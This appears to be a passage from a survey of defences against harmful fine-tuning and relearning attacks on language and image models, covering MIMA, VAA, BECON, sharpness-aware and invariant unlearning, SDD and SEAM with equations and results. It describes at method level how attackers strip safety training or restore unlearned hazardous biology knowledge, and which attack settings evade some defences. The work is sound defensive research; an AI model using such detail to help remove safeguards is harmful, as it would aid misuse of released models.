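A defender who maximises the mean of A and B would stretch the first axis, which gives a mean of 505, compared with 307 for the diagonal. The mean doesn't show that this defence helps an attacker who chooses B. A defender who maximises the worst case would stretch the diagonal, which gives 307 for both tasks, up from 100.

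But that choice lowers C from 100 to 10. The worst-case objective worked as intended for A and B, but the resulting robustness does not cover C. Stretching the first axis would have raised C to 307, although it was the poor choice for A and B.

Adding C to the list would not help, because each of the two stretches would then have a worst case of 10, which is worse than leaving the extractor unchanged. More generally, whichever direction the defender stretches, some task has data that vary little along that direction and a lot across it, and the stretch makes that task easier. If the family contains such a task for every direction, and the benign condition number may not exceed 10, the best worst case is the original 100, so the defender should leave the extractor unchanged. The defender can gain only by ruling out some tasks in advance. Whether a task outside the list then becomes harder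 or easier depends on how its data vary along and across the stretched direction.

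## Defending against several named harms at once

Three methods published since 2024 protect against several harms or across different kinds of example. MIMA, from Zheng and Yeh's *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024), immunizes an image generator against two or three concepts at a time. VAA, from *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, applies group DRO to the examples a developer uses for safety training. BECON, by Nguyen and colleagues, flattens the loss an attacker would minimize and gives some harmful examples more weight than others.

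None of these methods minimizes the best result an attacker could reach over a set of harmful tasks. MIMA has separate harmful tasks but averages over them, while VAA has a worst-case objective but no separate harmful tasks.

| Method | What varies | How the method weights it | Worst case optimized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMA | Harmful concepts | Equally | No |
| VAA | Two groups of the defender's safety examples | By the model's current loss on each group | Yes, over the two groups |
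| BECON | Harmful examples in one training batch | By how much a small attack step changes the loss on each | Only softly, within the batch |

### MIMA: one simulated attack per concept

IMMA, an earlier method by Zheng and Yeh, simulates an attacker who teaches the image generator a single concept. A model immunized against Van Gogh's style resisted training on that style, but an attacker could still restore Monet's and Picasso's. Zheng and Yeh also tried running IMMA for cars, castles and guitars in turn, but this did not work well, and the model became worse at generating other things.

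MIMA instead handles all the concepts in every training round. For each concept $n$, it copies the current weights $\theta$ and takes one gradient step on images of that concept, as an attacker would:

$$\theta'_n = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(x_n, c_n; \theta).$$

Here $L$ is the generator's usual training loss, $x_n$ are images of the concept, $c_n$ is the text that names it and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The method then merges the copies into a single model $\theta'$ and changes the original weights so that the merged model does badly on other images $\tilde{x}_n$ of every concept:

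$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_n L(\tilde{x}_n, c_n; \theta').$$

The plus sign means that this outer update, with learning rate $\beta$, raises the loss.

Merging treats two kinds of weights differently. The key and value matrices are the part of the network through which the words of a prompt influence the image. Let $W$ be such a matrix in the original model, $W_n$ the same matrix in copy $n$, and $C_{\text{reg}}$ the text of ordinary prompts such as "artwork". The merged matrix $\varphi$ solves

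$$\min_\varphi \; \| C_{\text{reg}}\varphi - C_{\text{reg}}W \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_n \varphi = c_n W_n \;\text{ for every } n.$$

It must therefore process the name of each concept exactly as the copy trained on that concept does, and otherwise stay close to the original. The problem has a closed-form solution, so the outer update can pass gradients through it.

For all other weights, MIMA takes the plain average of the copies. Since every copy has taken a single step from the same starting point, that average equals one step on the mean loss:

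$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \theta'_n = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_n L(x_n, c_n; \theta) \Big).$$

A defender who pooled the images of all $N$ concepts and simulated one attack on the mixture would get the same result for these weights. Merging can give a different result only in the key and value matrices.

The outer sum weights every concept equally. Zheng and Yeh do not report a worst-case version, which would give more weight to the concept that the merged model still generates best, much as Task-Robust MAML gives more weight to the task with the largest loss.

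### MIMA's results with two and three concepts

Zheng and Yeh tested MIMA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against two baselines derived from IMMA. One, the joint baseline, runs IMMA on the pooled images of all the concepts. The other, Compose, merges the key and value matrices and leaves all other weights fixed.

In two of the three tasks, the attacker used LoRA to restore painters' styles or everyday objects that an erasure method had removed from the model. In the third, the attacker taught the model particular items, such as one pet or one piece of furniture, from four to six photographs. Zheng and Yeh averaged the third task's results over four fine-tuning methods. For each task, they drew five random sets of two concepts and five of three. The table shows the SGR, averaged over the sets and over two or three measures of image similarity.

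| Task | Joint | Compose | MIMA | MIMA, two concepts | MIMA, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring styles | 5.4 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Restoring objects | 3.0 | 10.8 | 25.6 | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| Learning particular items | 8.8 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 11.7 |

MIMA gave the most protection in all three tasks. Going from two concepts to three increased protection for styles and reduced it for objects and particular items. The sets are random, so part of this could be due to which concepts they contain. But three of the sets of three styles include a tested pair, and each had a higher SGR than that pair. Two of the sets of three objects include a tested pair, and both had a lower SGR than the pair.

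Compose shows the same pattern as MIMA, rising from 10.1 to 16.8 for styles and falling from 14.3 to 7.2 for objects. The pattern may reflect the concepts and the attack more than how well a defence scales. Every figure comes from a single run, and no set had more than three concepts.

The results were more favourable when measured with an image classifier than with the similarity measures. For three sets of three objects, the classifier recognized the object in 39.0 percent of the images when the attacked model had no immunization, compared with 15.6 percent with the joint baseline, 17.6 percent with Compose and 1.4 percent with MIMA. An SGR in the twenties can therefore occur even when the images no longer show the object. MIMA also reduced recognition of other objects, from 81.7 percent of the images before immunization to 77.1 percent.

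Both measures average over the concepts in a set, so a set with one badly protected concept could still score well. In the sample generated images for the restoration tasks, the attacker trains on all the protected concepts at once, but a real attacker may want only one. Another group has since retested MIMA against attackers who don't follow the setup Zheng and Yeh assumed.

### VAA: sorting the defender's safety examples

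VAA addresses the hosted setting. The provider's safety data pair harmful questions with safe answers. After harmful fine-tuning, the model still answers some of these questions safely but gives harmful answers to others. VAA identifies the examples the model tends to forget and emphasizes them in training.

To do this, the researchers give a model ordinary safety training and then fine-tune it on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, with 10 percent harmful examples mixed in. At $T$ points during this trial run, they put the safety questions to the model again. For example $i$, they count

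$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[ \text{HS}_i^t > \text{HS}_i^0 \big],$$

where $\text{HS}_i^t$ is 1 if the answer at point $t$ is harmful and 0 if it is safe, and $\text{HS}_i^0$ is the value before the run. Examples with a count above zero form the vulnerable group. The rest form the other, considerably larger, group.

This sorting helps only if a customer's fine-tuning makes the model forget roughly the same examples as the trial run. In the researchers' tests, the forgotten examples overlapped substantially when the share of harmful data rose from 0 to 10 or 20 percent and when the benign task changed. The loss on vulnerable examples was also more sensitive to small changes in the weights, which may be why the model forgets them first during fine-tuning.

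Safety training then starts again, this time as group DRO with two groups. Each group has a probability $q_i$, and both start at one half. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a group $i$ according to these probabilities, and then draws examples from that group.
2. It computes a small change to the weights, $\epsilon_i = \alpha \nabla \ell_i(\theta) / \|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\|$, in the direction that raises the loss $\ell_i$ on the safe answers fastest.
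3. It combines the loss with and without this change: $f_i = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$.
4. It multiplies $q_i$ by $e^{\eta_q f_i / q_i}$ and rescales both probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It takes a gradient step on the model's weights to lower $f_i$.

The number $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its weights change.

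Sagawa and colleagues multiply the model's update by the group's weight, whereas VAA draws the weaker group more often. VAA therefore observes the loss of only one group per step, and dividing by $q_i$ corrects for this. Suppose a group has a probability $q_i = 0.2$ of being drawn and $f_i = 1$. The algorithm records a value of 5 when it draws the group, which happens in one step out of five on average, so the average value per step is 1.

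VAA optimizes for the worst case over the two groups, but these divide the defender's safety data rather than the tasks an attacker might choose. Questions about malware and questions about fraud can be in the same group. Harmful training data are used only in the trial run, to help sort the examples. During safety training, the perturbation $\epsilon_i$ replaces a simulated attacker. It covers any small change to the weights that would damage the safe answers, whatever data caused it, but it is much smaller than the change a real attack would make.

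### VAA's results on four fine-tuning tasks

The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter Llama model safety training on 2,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on four tasks: judging film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following general instructions (AlpacaEval). Harmful examples from BeaverTails made up 10 percent of the fine-tuning data for each task.

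The VAA paper compares VAA with ordinary safety training, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers even when something disturbs its activations. Booster reduces how far the harmful loss falls after one harmful training step. The table shows the harmful scores after fine-tuning.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
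| Ordinary safety training | 32.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| RepNoise | 27.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Booster | 25.9 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| VAA | 20.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 |

VAA had the lowest harmful score on every task without reducing the model's average task accuracy. However, about a quarter of the answers were still harmful, and the improvement on AlpacaEval was only 3.4 points. VAA also lowered the harmful score from 23.1 to 12.4 when the fine-tuning data for SST-2 contained no harmful examples. Training took about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary safety training.

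In further tests on SST-2, a version of the method without group DRO scored 26.4, about halfway between ordinary safety training and the full method. The perturbation and group DRO thus each seem to account for roughly half of the improvement.

The adaptive sampling matters too. When the researchers fixed the sampling probabilities to offset differences in group size, the score was 28.6, which is worse than with no groups. Training only on the vulnerable examples gave 29.3. These figures agree with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that fixed weights may not be able to replace adaptive ones. The method also tolerated some sorting errors. With 10 percent of the examples swapped between groups, the score rose only from 20.0 to 21.1.

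A provider may not need to repeat the trial run for each new model. To train Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer, the researchers reused the groups they had found with Llama. After five passes over the fine-tuning data, Qwen's harmful score was 22.1, compared with 33.1 after ordinary safety training.

These experiments all varied the benign task, but the safety examples, the harmful examples in the attack and the test questions always came from different samples of BeaverTails. The results therefore show that VAA works for customers with different purposes, but not whether it works against an attacker who uses another harmful dataset.

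### BECON's argument about the condition number

BECON again uses harmful data and considers the shape of the harmful loss. It is motivated by a known weakness of the condition-number account, which gives only an upper bound on the attacker's remaining error.

The loss can fall quickly despite a large condition number. In an illustrative example that is not from the paper, a loss has two parameters, with curvatures of 1,000 and 1 and an initial error of 1 in each. The condition number is 1,000 and the initial loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1000 + 1) = 500.5$. One gradient step of size $1/1000$ removes the error in the steep direction and leaves a loss of about 0.5. The other parameter will take thousands more steps to converge, but the attacker has already eliminated 99.9 percent of the loss.

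Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for lower bounds on the loss that remains. Suppose that the curvature lies between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ everywhere. For a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, their proof uses the inequality

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \eta \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\, \sigma_{\min}}{2}\Big) \|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

The inequality allows a step to reduce the harmful loss a lot where the gradient is large, but not where it is small, whatever the condition number. A defender should therefore put the released model on a plateau of the harmful loss, where the gradient is close to zero.

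The curvature still matters, because a gradient is also small close to the attacker's goal. With $\mathcal{L}^*$ as the lowest possible harmful loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^* \le \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}.$$

Unless $\sigma_{\min}$ is small, a model with a small harmful gradient is already nearly as harmful as it can get. A plateau far above $\mathcal{L}^*$ therefore requires a small $\sigma_{\min}$, and lowering $\sigma_{\min}$ is one way to raise the condition number.

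The lower bounds from Nguyen and colleagues are high when the condition number is large and the gradients along the attacker's path are small. They hold for a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who computes each gradient on the full dataset, but a language model's loss is not bowl-shaped and attackers usually train on small batches. BECON flattens the loss only near the released weights, so an attacker who trains long enough or with large enough steps may leave the flat region.

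### How BECON weights harmful examples

To create the plateau, BECON takes a small step of length $\rho$ in the attacker's direction,

$$\theta_{\text{pert}} = \theta - \rho\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|},$$

and checks how much the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ changes. For short steps, the loss falls by about $\rho \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|$, so making this fall smaller also makes the gradient smaller. The effect of the step differs between examples. BECON measures the change $\Delta_i$ in the loss $\ell_i$ on each harmful example and turns the changes into weights with a softmax function:

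$$\Delta_i = |\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{pert}})|, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\Delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} = \sum_i w_i \big( \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{pert}}) \big).$$

The temperature $\tau$, which is 0.5 in the main experiments, controls how unequal the weights are. At this temperature, two examples whose losses change by 0.5 and 1.0 get weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. The paper's formula includes these weights, but its printed algorithm leaves them out.

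Nguyen and colleagues present the weighting as a way to prioritize the most sensitive examples. The following comparison with DRO is not theirs. Suppose a defender looks for the weights $q$ under which the average change is largest, but pays a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the problem is

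$$\max_q \; \sum_i q_i \Delta_i - \tau\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{uniform}),$$

and its solution is exactly $q_i = w_i$. A high temperature brings the objective close to an average, and a low one brings it close to the worst example. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, use KL-based DRO in a method called WARDEN to defend against harmful prompts, a different threat in which the attacker does not change the weights.

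BECON's weights therefore give a soft worst case over the harmful examples in one batch, usually 16 from a single dataset. If $i$ indexed harmful tasks instead, with an attack on each, the same formula would give a soft worst case over a task family.

BECON raises the condition number with a separate pair of terms. Computing the curvature of a large language model exactly is too expensive, so the method splits each harmful batch into smaller parts of four examples and computes the gradient $g_k$ of each part. Up to a constant, the largest squared length $\|g_k\|^2$ is a lower bound on the largest curvature, and the smallest is an upper bound on the smallest curvature, both for an approximation computed from the batch. The full objective is

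$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k \|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \|g_k\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The last term pulls against the plateau term, because it rewards a steep loss on one part of the batch. An attacker whose data resemble that part might benefit, and the experiments do not check for this.

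### BECON's results on BeaverTails

Nguyen and colleagues first tested BECON in the hosted setting on three language models and three tasks, with 20 percent harmful data. BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine combinations and came second to Booster in the ninth. The table gives the harmful scores for Llama-2-7B, including those for versions of BECON that use only some of its terms.

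| Task | Ordinary safety training | Booster | Plateau term only | Condition-number terms only | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.3 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| AG News | 34.6 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| GSM8K | 23.9 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 20.1 | 3.7 |

Only the GSM8K result clearly supports the claim that a defence needs both parts. On that task, the condition-number terms did little by themselves, and the combination did much better than either part. On the other two tasks, the condition-number terms alone did about as well as the full method.

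The table also allows a rough test of the softmax weights. Booster penalizes nearly the same one-step fall in the harmful loss but does not weight the examples. The version of BECON with only the plateau term does weight them, and it was at most 1.2 points better than Booster. Elsewhere, the paper reports 10.4 for this version on GSM8K, which would make it slightly worse than Booster. These results give little evidence that favouring the most sensitive examples helps much.

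Zheng and colleagues' older condition-number method, adapted to Llama-2-7B, scored 38.6, 38.0 and 27.8 on the three tasks, slightly worse than ordinary safety training. This fits the argument that the condition number alone is not enough. However, Nguyen and colleagues made the adaptation themselves, and their own condition-number terms worked much better, so how a method approximates the curvature may matter as much as the theory.

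In the open-weight setting, the attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on harmful examples only. BECON's harmful score was 1.0 after five passes over the data, 27.5 after 20 and 52.5 after 100. TAR ended at about 55, RepNoise at about 56 and Booster at 52. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect to adding passes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Under the immunization conditions, this is weak resistance.

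BECON's results varied less between runs than RepNoise's. After 20 passes, RepNoise scored between 15.7 and 44.4 across three random seeds, and BECON between 24.6 and 27.5.

The defence moderately reduced the model's performance on harmless tasks. Accuracy fell from 76.3 to 71.7 percent on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and from 59.0 to 55.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The MMLU score fell by only half a point. After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, the immunized model solved 16.0 percent of the problems, compared with 18.2 percent for the original.

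Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON's terms to an unlearning method and then tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge in Zephyr-7B. After relearning on 60 samples, the model answered about 63 percent of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly with the unlearning method alone and about 36 percent with BECON's terms added. The samples came from the text the model had unlearned, so this experiment does not test transfer either.

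### BECON on a second harmful dataset

In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues immunized Llama-2-7B with BeaverTails as before, but took the harmful examples for the attack from PureBad-100, a separate dataset that other researchers had used in earlier attack experiments. These examples made up 10 percent of the fine-tuning data.

| Task | Ordinary safety training | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 15.8 | 2.7 |
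| AG News | 14.5 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 11.3 | 2.5 |

BECON's harmful scores correspond to an SGR of between 78 and 83. In a GSM8K attack that used the same share of BeaverTails examples, ordinary safety training had a harmful score of 15.6 and BECON 2.2. That is an SGR of about 86, compared with 78 for PureBad-100. Most of BECON's protection therefore carried over to PureBad-100, whereas RepNoise's failed against 100 examples from HEx-PHI.

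But the two experiments differ in severity. RepNoise faced an attacker who trained only on harmful examples, whereas here nine tenths of the data were harmless and the provider controlled the training. Without a special defence, this attack raised the harmful score only to between 11 and 16. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the open-weight attack with PureBad-100, and BECON's protection against that attack had already faded after 20 passes over familiar data.

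The experiment also covers only one model and compares BECON only with ordinary safety training. Without results for Booster or VAA, it is unclear whether BECON transfers better than other defences or PureBad-100 is just easy to resist. The test questions still came from BeaverTails, so the harmful score measures whether the new data taught the model to answer familiar kinds of harmful question, not whether it learned a kind of harm that BeaverTails lacks. Nguyen and colleagues expect weaker protection when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from the immunization data.

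## Defending against tasks that are not named in advance

MIMA, VAA and BECON all need examples of the harms they protect against. A defender who cannot list the attacker's tasks can instead look for a condition on the model that would make any attack fail.

A defender may know which harm to prevent but not what data an attacker will use. For example, a developer may want to keep a model from answering questions about hazardous biology, whatever text someone later trains it on. Sharpness-aware unlearning and invariant unlearning address this problem. SDD and SEAM could in principle also help when the harm itself is unknown, because they try to make harmful training damage the model's general ability.

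### Relearning as the worst small change to the weights

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) consider how far an attack moves the weights, and not which data cause the move. They start from ordinary unlearning, which minimizes a forget loss $\ell_f$ and a retain loss $\ell_r$. The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the text it should forget, and the retain loss is low when it does well on ordinary text. Relearning adds a change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$ that raises the forget loss again. If $\delta$ can have any direction but a length of at most $\rho$, the defender's problem is

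$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta) \Big].$$

The uncertainty set is now a ball of weights around the released model. It covers every dataset, harmful or benign, if training on it moves the weights by at most $\rho$.

Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly is too hard for a large model, so the method uses a straight-line approximation of the forget loss:

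$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta \cdot \nabla \ell_f(\theta).$$

The inner product is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and has the full length $\rho$. This gives

$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2}, \qquad \ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2.$$

The worst-case objective therefore adds a penalty on the slope of the forget loss. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights by $\delta^*$, computes the gradient of the forget loss there and uses it to update the original weights. It ignores how $\delta^*$ depends on $\theta$, because accounting for this would require second derivatives. Other researchers had developed this procedure, called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), to help models generalize. VAA uses the same perturbation to protect safe answers.

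A small slope helps against data that the defender has never seen. Whatever the direction of the gradient $g_{D'}$ on an attacker's dataset $D'$, one small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the forget loss by at most about

$$\eta\, \|g_{D'}\|_2 \, \|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2.$$

The bound applies only to the loss on the text the defender chose to unlearn. If that text is about biology, flattening the loss on it does not protect the model's refusals or its knowledge of chemistry.

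### Relearning results on hazardous biology

Fan and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B, using WMDP's biosecurity questions. Their basic unlearning method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the text to be forgotten as examples of what the model should not produce. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a few samples of that text. The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP questions, so lower is better for the defender. The middle column shows a version that averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights instead of using the loss under the worst change.

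| Attack | NPO | NPO with random changes | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 samples, one pass | 43 | 35 | 30 |
| 20 samples, two passes | 60 | 54 | 37 |
| 20 samples, three passes | 63 | 58 | 41 |
| 40 samples, one pass | 61 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 samples, one pass | 63 | 59 | 55 |

SAM slowed relearning in every test. Its advantage over random changes was largest when the attacker repeated the same 20 samples, which suggests that preparing for the worst direction is better than preparing for an average one. More varied data were harder to resist. With 60 samples, accuracy rose by 29 points with SAM, compared with 37 points for NPO alone.

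SAM lowered general ability slightly, with an MMLU score of 42 percent compared with 44 percent without it. SAM also preserved more of the unlearning when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 60 samples from harmless datasets of news, film reviews or school mathematics. But all the hazardous samples came from the text the model had unlearned, so these tests do not cover an attacker with hazardous text from another source.

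### Why a small ball need not contain a long attack

The main experiments used a radius of $\rho = 0.01$. With a radius of 0.001, SAM helped little, and with 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning.

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how small this ball is. Many attackers use the Adam optimizer, which in its first steps changes each parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. In a model with $d$ parameters, one such step has a length of about $\eta\sqrt{d}$. For seven billion parameters and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, this is

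$$10^{-5} \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.84,$$

or 84 times the radius. Full fine-tuning could therefore leave the ball in a single step. An attack that starts with a lower learning rate takes shorter steps at first, but it can take hundreds of them.

SAM may still help outside the ball, since a loss that is flat near the released weights may stay fairly flat for some distance. The table suggests that it does. But the objective doesn't guarantee this, and the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as the distance grows. Even inside the ball, the first-order solution can miss the worst change if the loss curves sharply in another direction.

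### From invariant risk minimization to ILU

Invariant unlearning takes its condition from domain generalization. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that allow one and the same predictor to be optimal in every training environment, where an environment is a dataset collected under particular circumstances. Let $\phi$ be the part of the model that computes features, $w$ the predictor on top of it, and $\ell_i$ the loss in environment $i$ with data $D_i$. IRM solves

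$$\min_{\phi, w} \sum_i \ell_i(w \circ \phi; D_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{w'} \ell_i(w' \circ \phi; D_i) \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Suppose one collection of bird photographs shows most waterbirds on water and another shows most of them on land. A model that relies on the background needs a different predictor for each collection, but if it relies on the bird's shape, one predictor can be best for both.

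The constraint is hard to enforce in a large network, so a common version of IRM replaces it with a penalty. This version multiplies the model's output by a single number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalizes the slope of each loss with respect to $w$. The penalty is zero when slightly scaling the outputs up or down would not improve any of the losses.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, treat each later fine-tuning dataset as an environment. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds the penalty to an ordinary unlearning objective $\ell_u$:

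$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^N \Big\| \nabla_w\, \ell_i(w \circ \theta; D_i)\big|_{w=1} \Big\|_2^2.$$

The fine-tuning datasets can have nothing to do with the unlearned material. In most experiments there is only one, the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

The penalty is a weak condition because it controls the loss on $D_i$ in only one direction, the scaling of the outputs, while fine-tuning can change billions of weights. A model with a penalty of zero can still change a lot during fine-tuning, and models protected by ILU still learn new tasks about as well as other models. IRM also assumes that the environments share a task, whereas unlearning biology and solving arithmetic problems are different tasks. ILU therefore has to be justified by experiments.

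### ILU's robustness to benign fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues combined ILU with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. They applied the combination to Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned the model on six tasks until its accuracy on each stopped improving. The table gives the percentage of WMDP's biosecurity questions answered correctly, averaged over three points during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, both unlearned models scored 32 percent, and the original model scored 64 percent.

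| Fine-tuning data | Task | RMU | RMU with ILU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 59 | 36 |
| AG News | Sorting news by topic | 58 | 33 |
| SST-2 | Judging film reviews | 58 | 38 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 58 | 33 |
| MNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 59 | 35 |
| QQP | Recognizing duplicate questions | 59 | 34 |
| Average | | 58 | 35 |

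Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 23 percent, meaning 23 percentage points, across six benign tasks. Five of the tasks were new to the defence, and the gain on those five was as large as on GSM8K. The protected model also learned the six tasks about as well as the model without ILU.

One dataset was enough for the penalty to work, and adding more did not help. When the penalty covered GSM8K, AG News and WinoGrande together, the average was 36 percent. With NPO as the unlearning method, three datasets did worse than one, at 48 percent compared with 44. Wang and colleagues suggest that several datasets make the optimization harder. But the success with one dataset also casts doubt on invariance as the explanation, because invariance requires more than one environment. The penalty may instead work by smoothing the loss, an effect the researchers consider likely.

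They also compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. After NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes from unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two changes. After ILU, the two changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.09. This fits ILU's better results but does not explain why the penalty had this effect.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU and TAR both kept average accuracy on hazardous questions at about 30 percent during fine-tuning on the same six benign tasks, compared with 39 percent for NPO alone. Training took about two hours with ILU and about five days with TAR, which simulates attacks. But TAR is designed to withstand attackers with hazardous data, so a tie on benign tasks is weak evidence of how the two compare against such attackers.

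In their one test with harmful data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on 60 samples of the text it had unlearned. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 32 to 64 percent with RMU alone, from 32 to 46 percent with ILU, and from 34 to 40 percent with SAM. ILU thus gave substantial protection against hazardous data, although mathematics problems were its only training environment. SAM did better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its use of prior knowledge about the attack.

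The size of SAM's benefit is uncertain, however. With NPO and SAM, the attack raised accuracy by only two points in this study but by 29 points in that of Fan and colleagues, although both used the same model and 60 samples. Before the attack, unlearning had lowered accuracy to 26 percent in the earlier study, with a large loss of general ability, but only to 44 percent in this one.

### Self-degraded defence

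SAM and ILU are designed to keep one body of knowledge inaccessible. A defender can instead accept that harmful training will change the model and try to make that change ruin the model. Henderson and colleagues took this approach for a single task with MLAC, and two methods from 2025 apply it to large language models.

In *SDD* (self-degraded defence), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) use only ordinary fine-tuning on unusual data. They paired each of 8,000 harmful requests from 14 categories of BeaverTails with a good answer to a different question. For instance, a request for help with bullying a child might be paired with a short text about a well-known author. They used a similarity check to remove answers that happened to be relevant. The defender needs harmful requests for this method but no harmful answers.

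The idea is that an attacker who trains the model to answer harmful requests also trains it away from its earlier responses to them. If those responses were sensible text about harmless subjects, the attack should make sensible text less likely in general. But making text about an author less likely after a harmful request need not make it less likely after a question about that author. Chen and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can lower general accuracy in a simplified model under some settings, but they do not show that real language models have those settings.

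They tested the defence on harmful data it had not used, fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests from a separate dataset, AdvBench. After 100 examples, 80 percent of the undefended model's answers received the highest harmfulness rating, and none of the defended model's did. With a version of Llama-2-7B that had no earlier safety training, the figures were 43.3 percent without the defence and 18.1 percent with it. The defended chat model's average rating stayed between 1.57 and 2.57 on a five-point scale, so some of its answers may still have been partly harmful.

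The attack also lowered the defended chat model's MMLU score from 47.0 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Benign fine-tuning on conversations instead raised it to 49.1 percent. The comparison includes no score for the undefended model after the attack, so it does not show how much of the drop comes from SDD and how much from the attack alone.

An attacker can probably avoid the damage. Hossain and colleagues searched for attack settings that preserve general ability, and with those settings SDD performed about the same as no defence on two newer models.

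### SEAM and opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build the link between harmful training and general damage into the loss. Their method, SEAM, uses the gradient $g_a$ of the loss on harmful examples and the gradient $g_b$ of the loss on benign ones. It trains the model to make the cosine between them as low as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a(\theta) \cdot g_b(\theta)}{\|g_a(\theta)\| \, \|g_b(\theta)\|}.$$

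If the two gradients point in opposite directions, every small step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

An attack of only a few steps might do too little damage, so SEAM also lengthens the attack. One extra term raises the loss on harmful answers, and another keeps the loss on refusals of the same requests low. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta),$$

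where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ is the unlearning term and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ the refusal term.

Minimizing the cosine requires second derivatives of the losses, which are too expensive to compute for a large model. SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at two nearby points. If $H_a$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss and $u$ is a direction, then

$$H_a u \approx \frac{g_a(\theta + \epsilon u) - g_a(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

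for a small $\epsilon$. The error shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, but very small values cause rounding problems.

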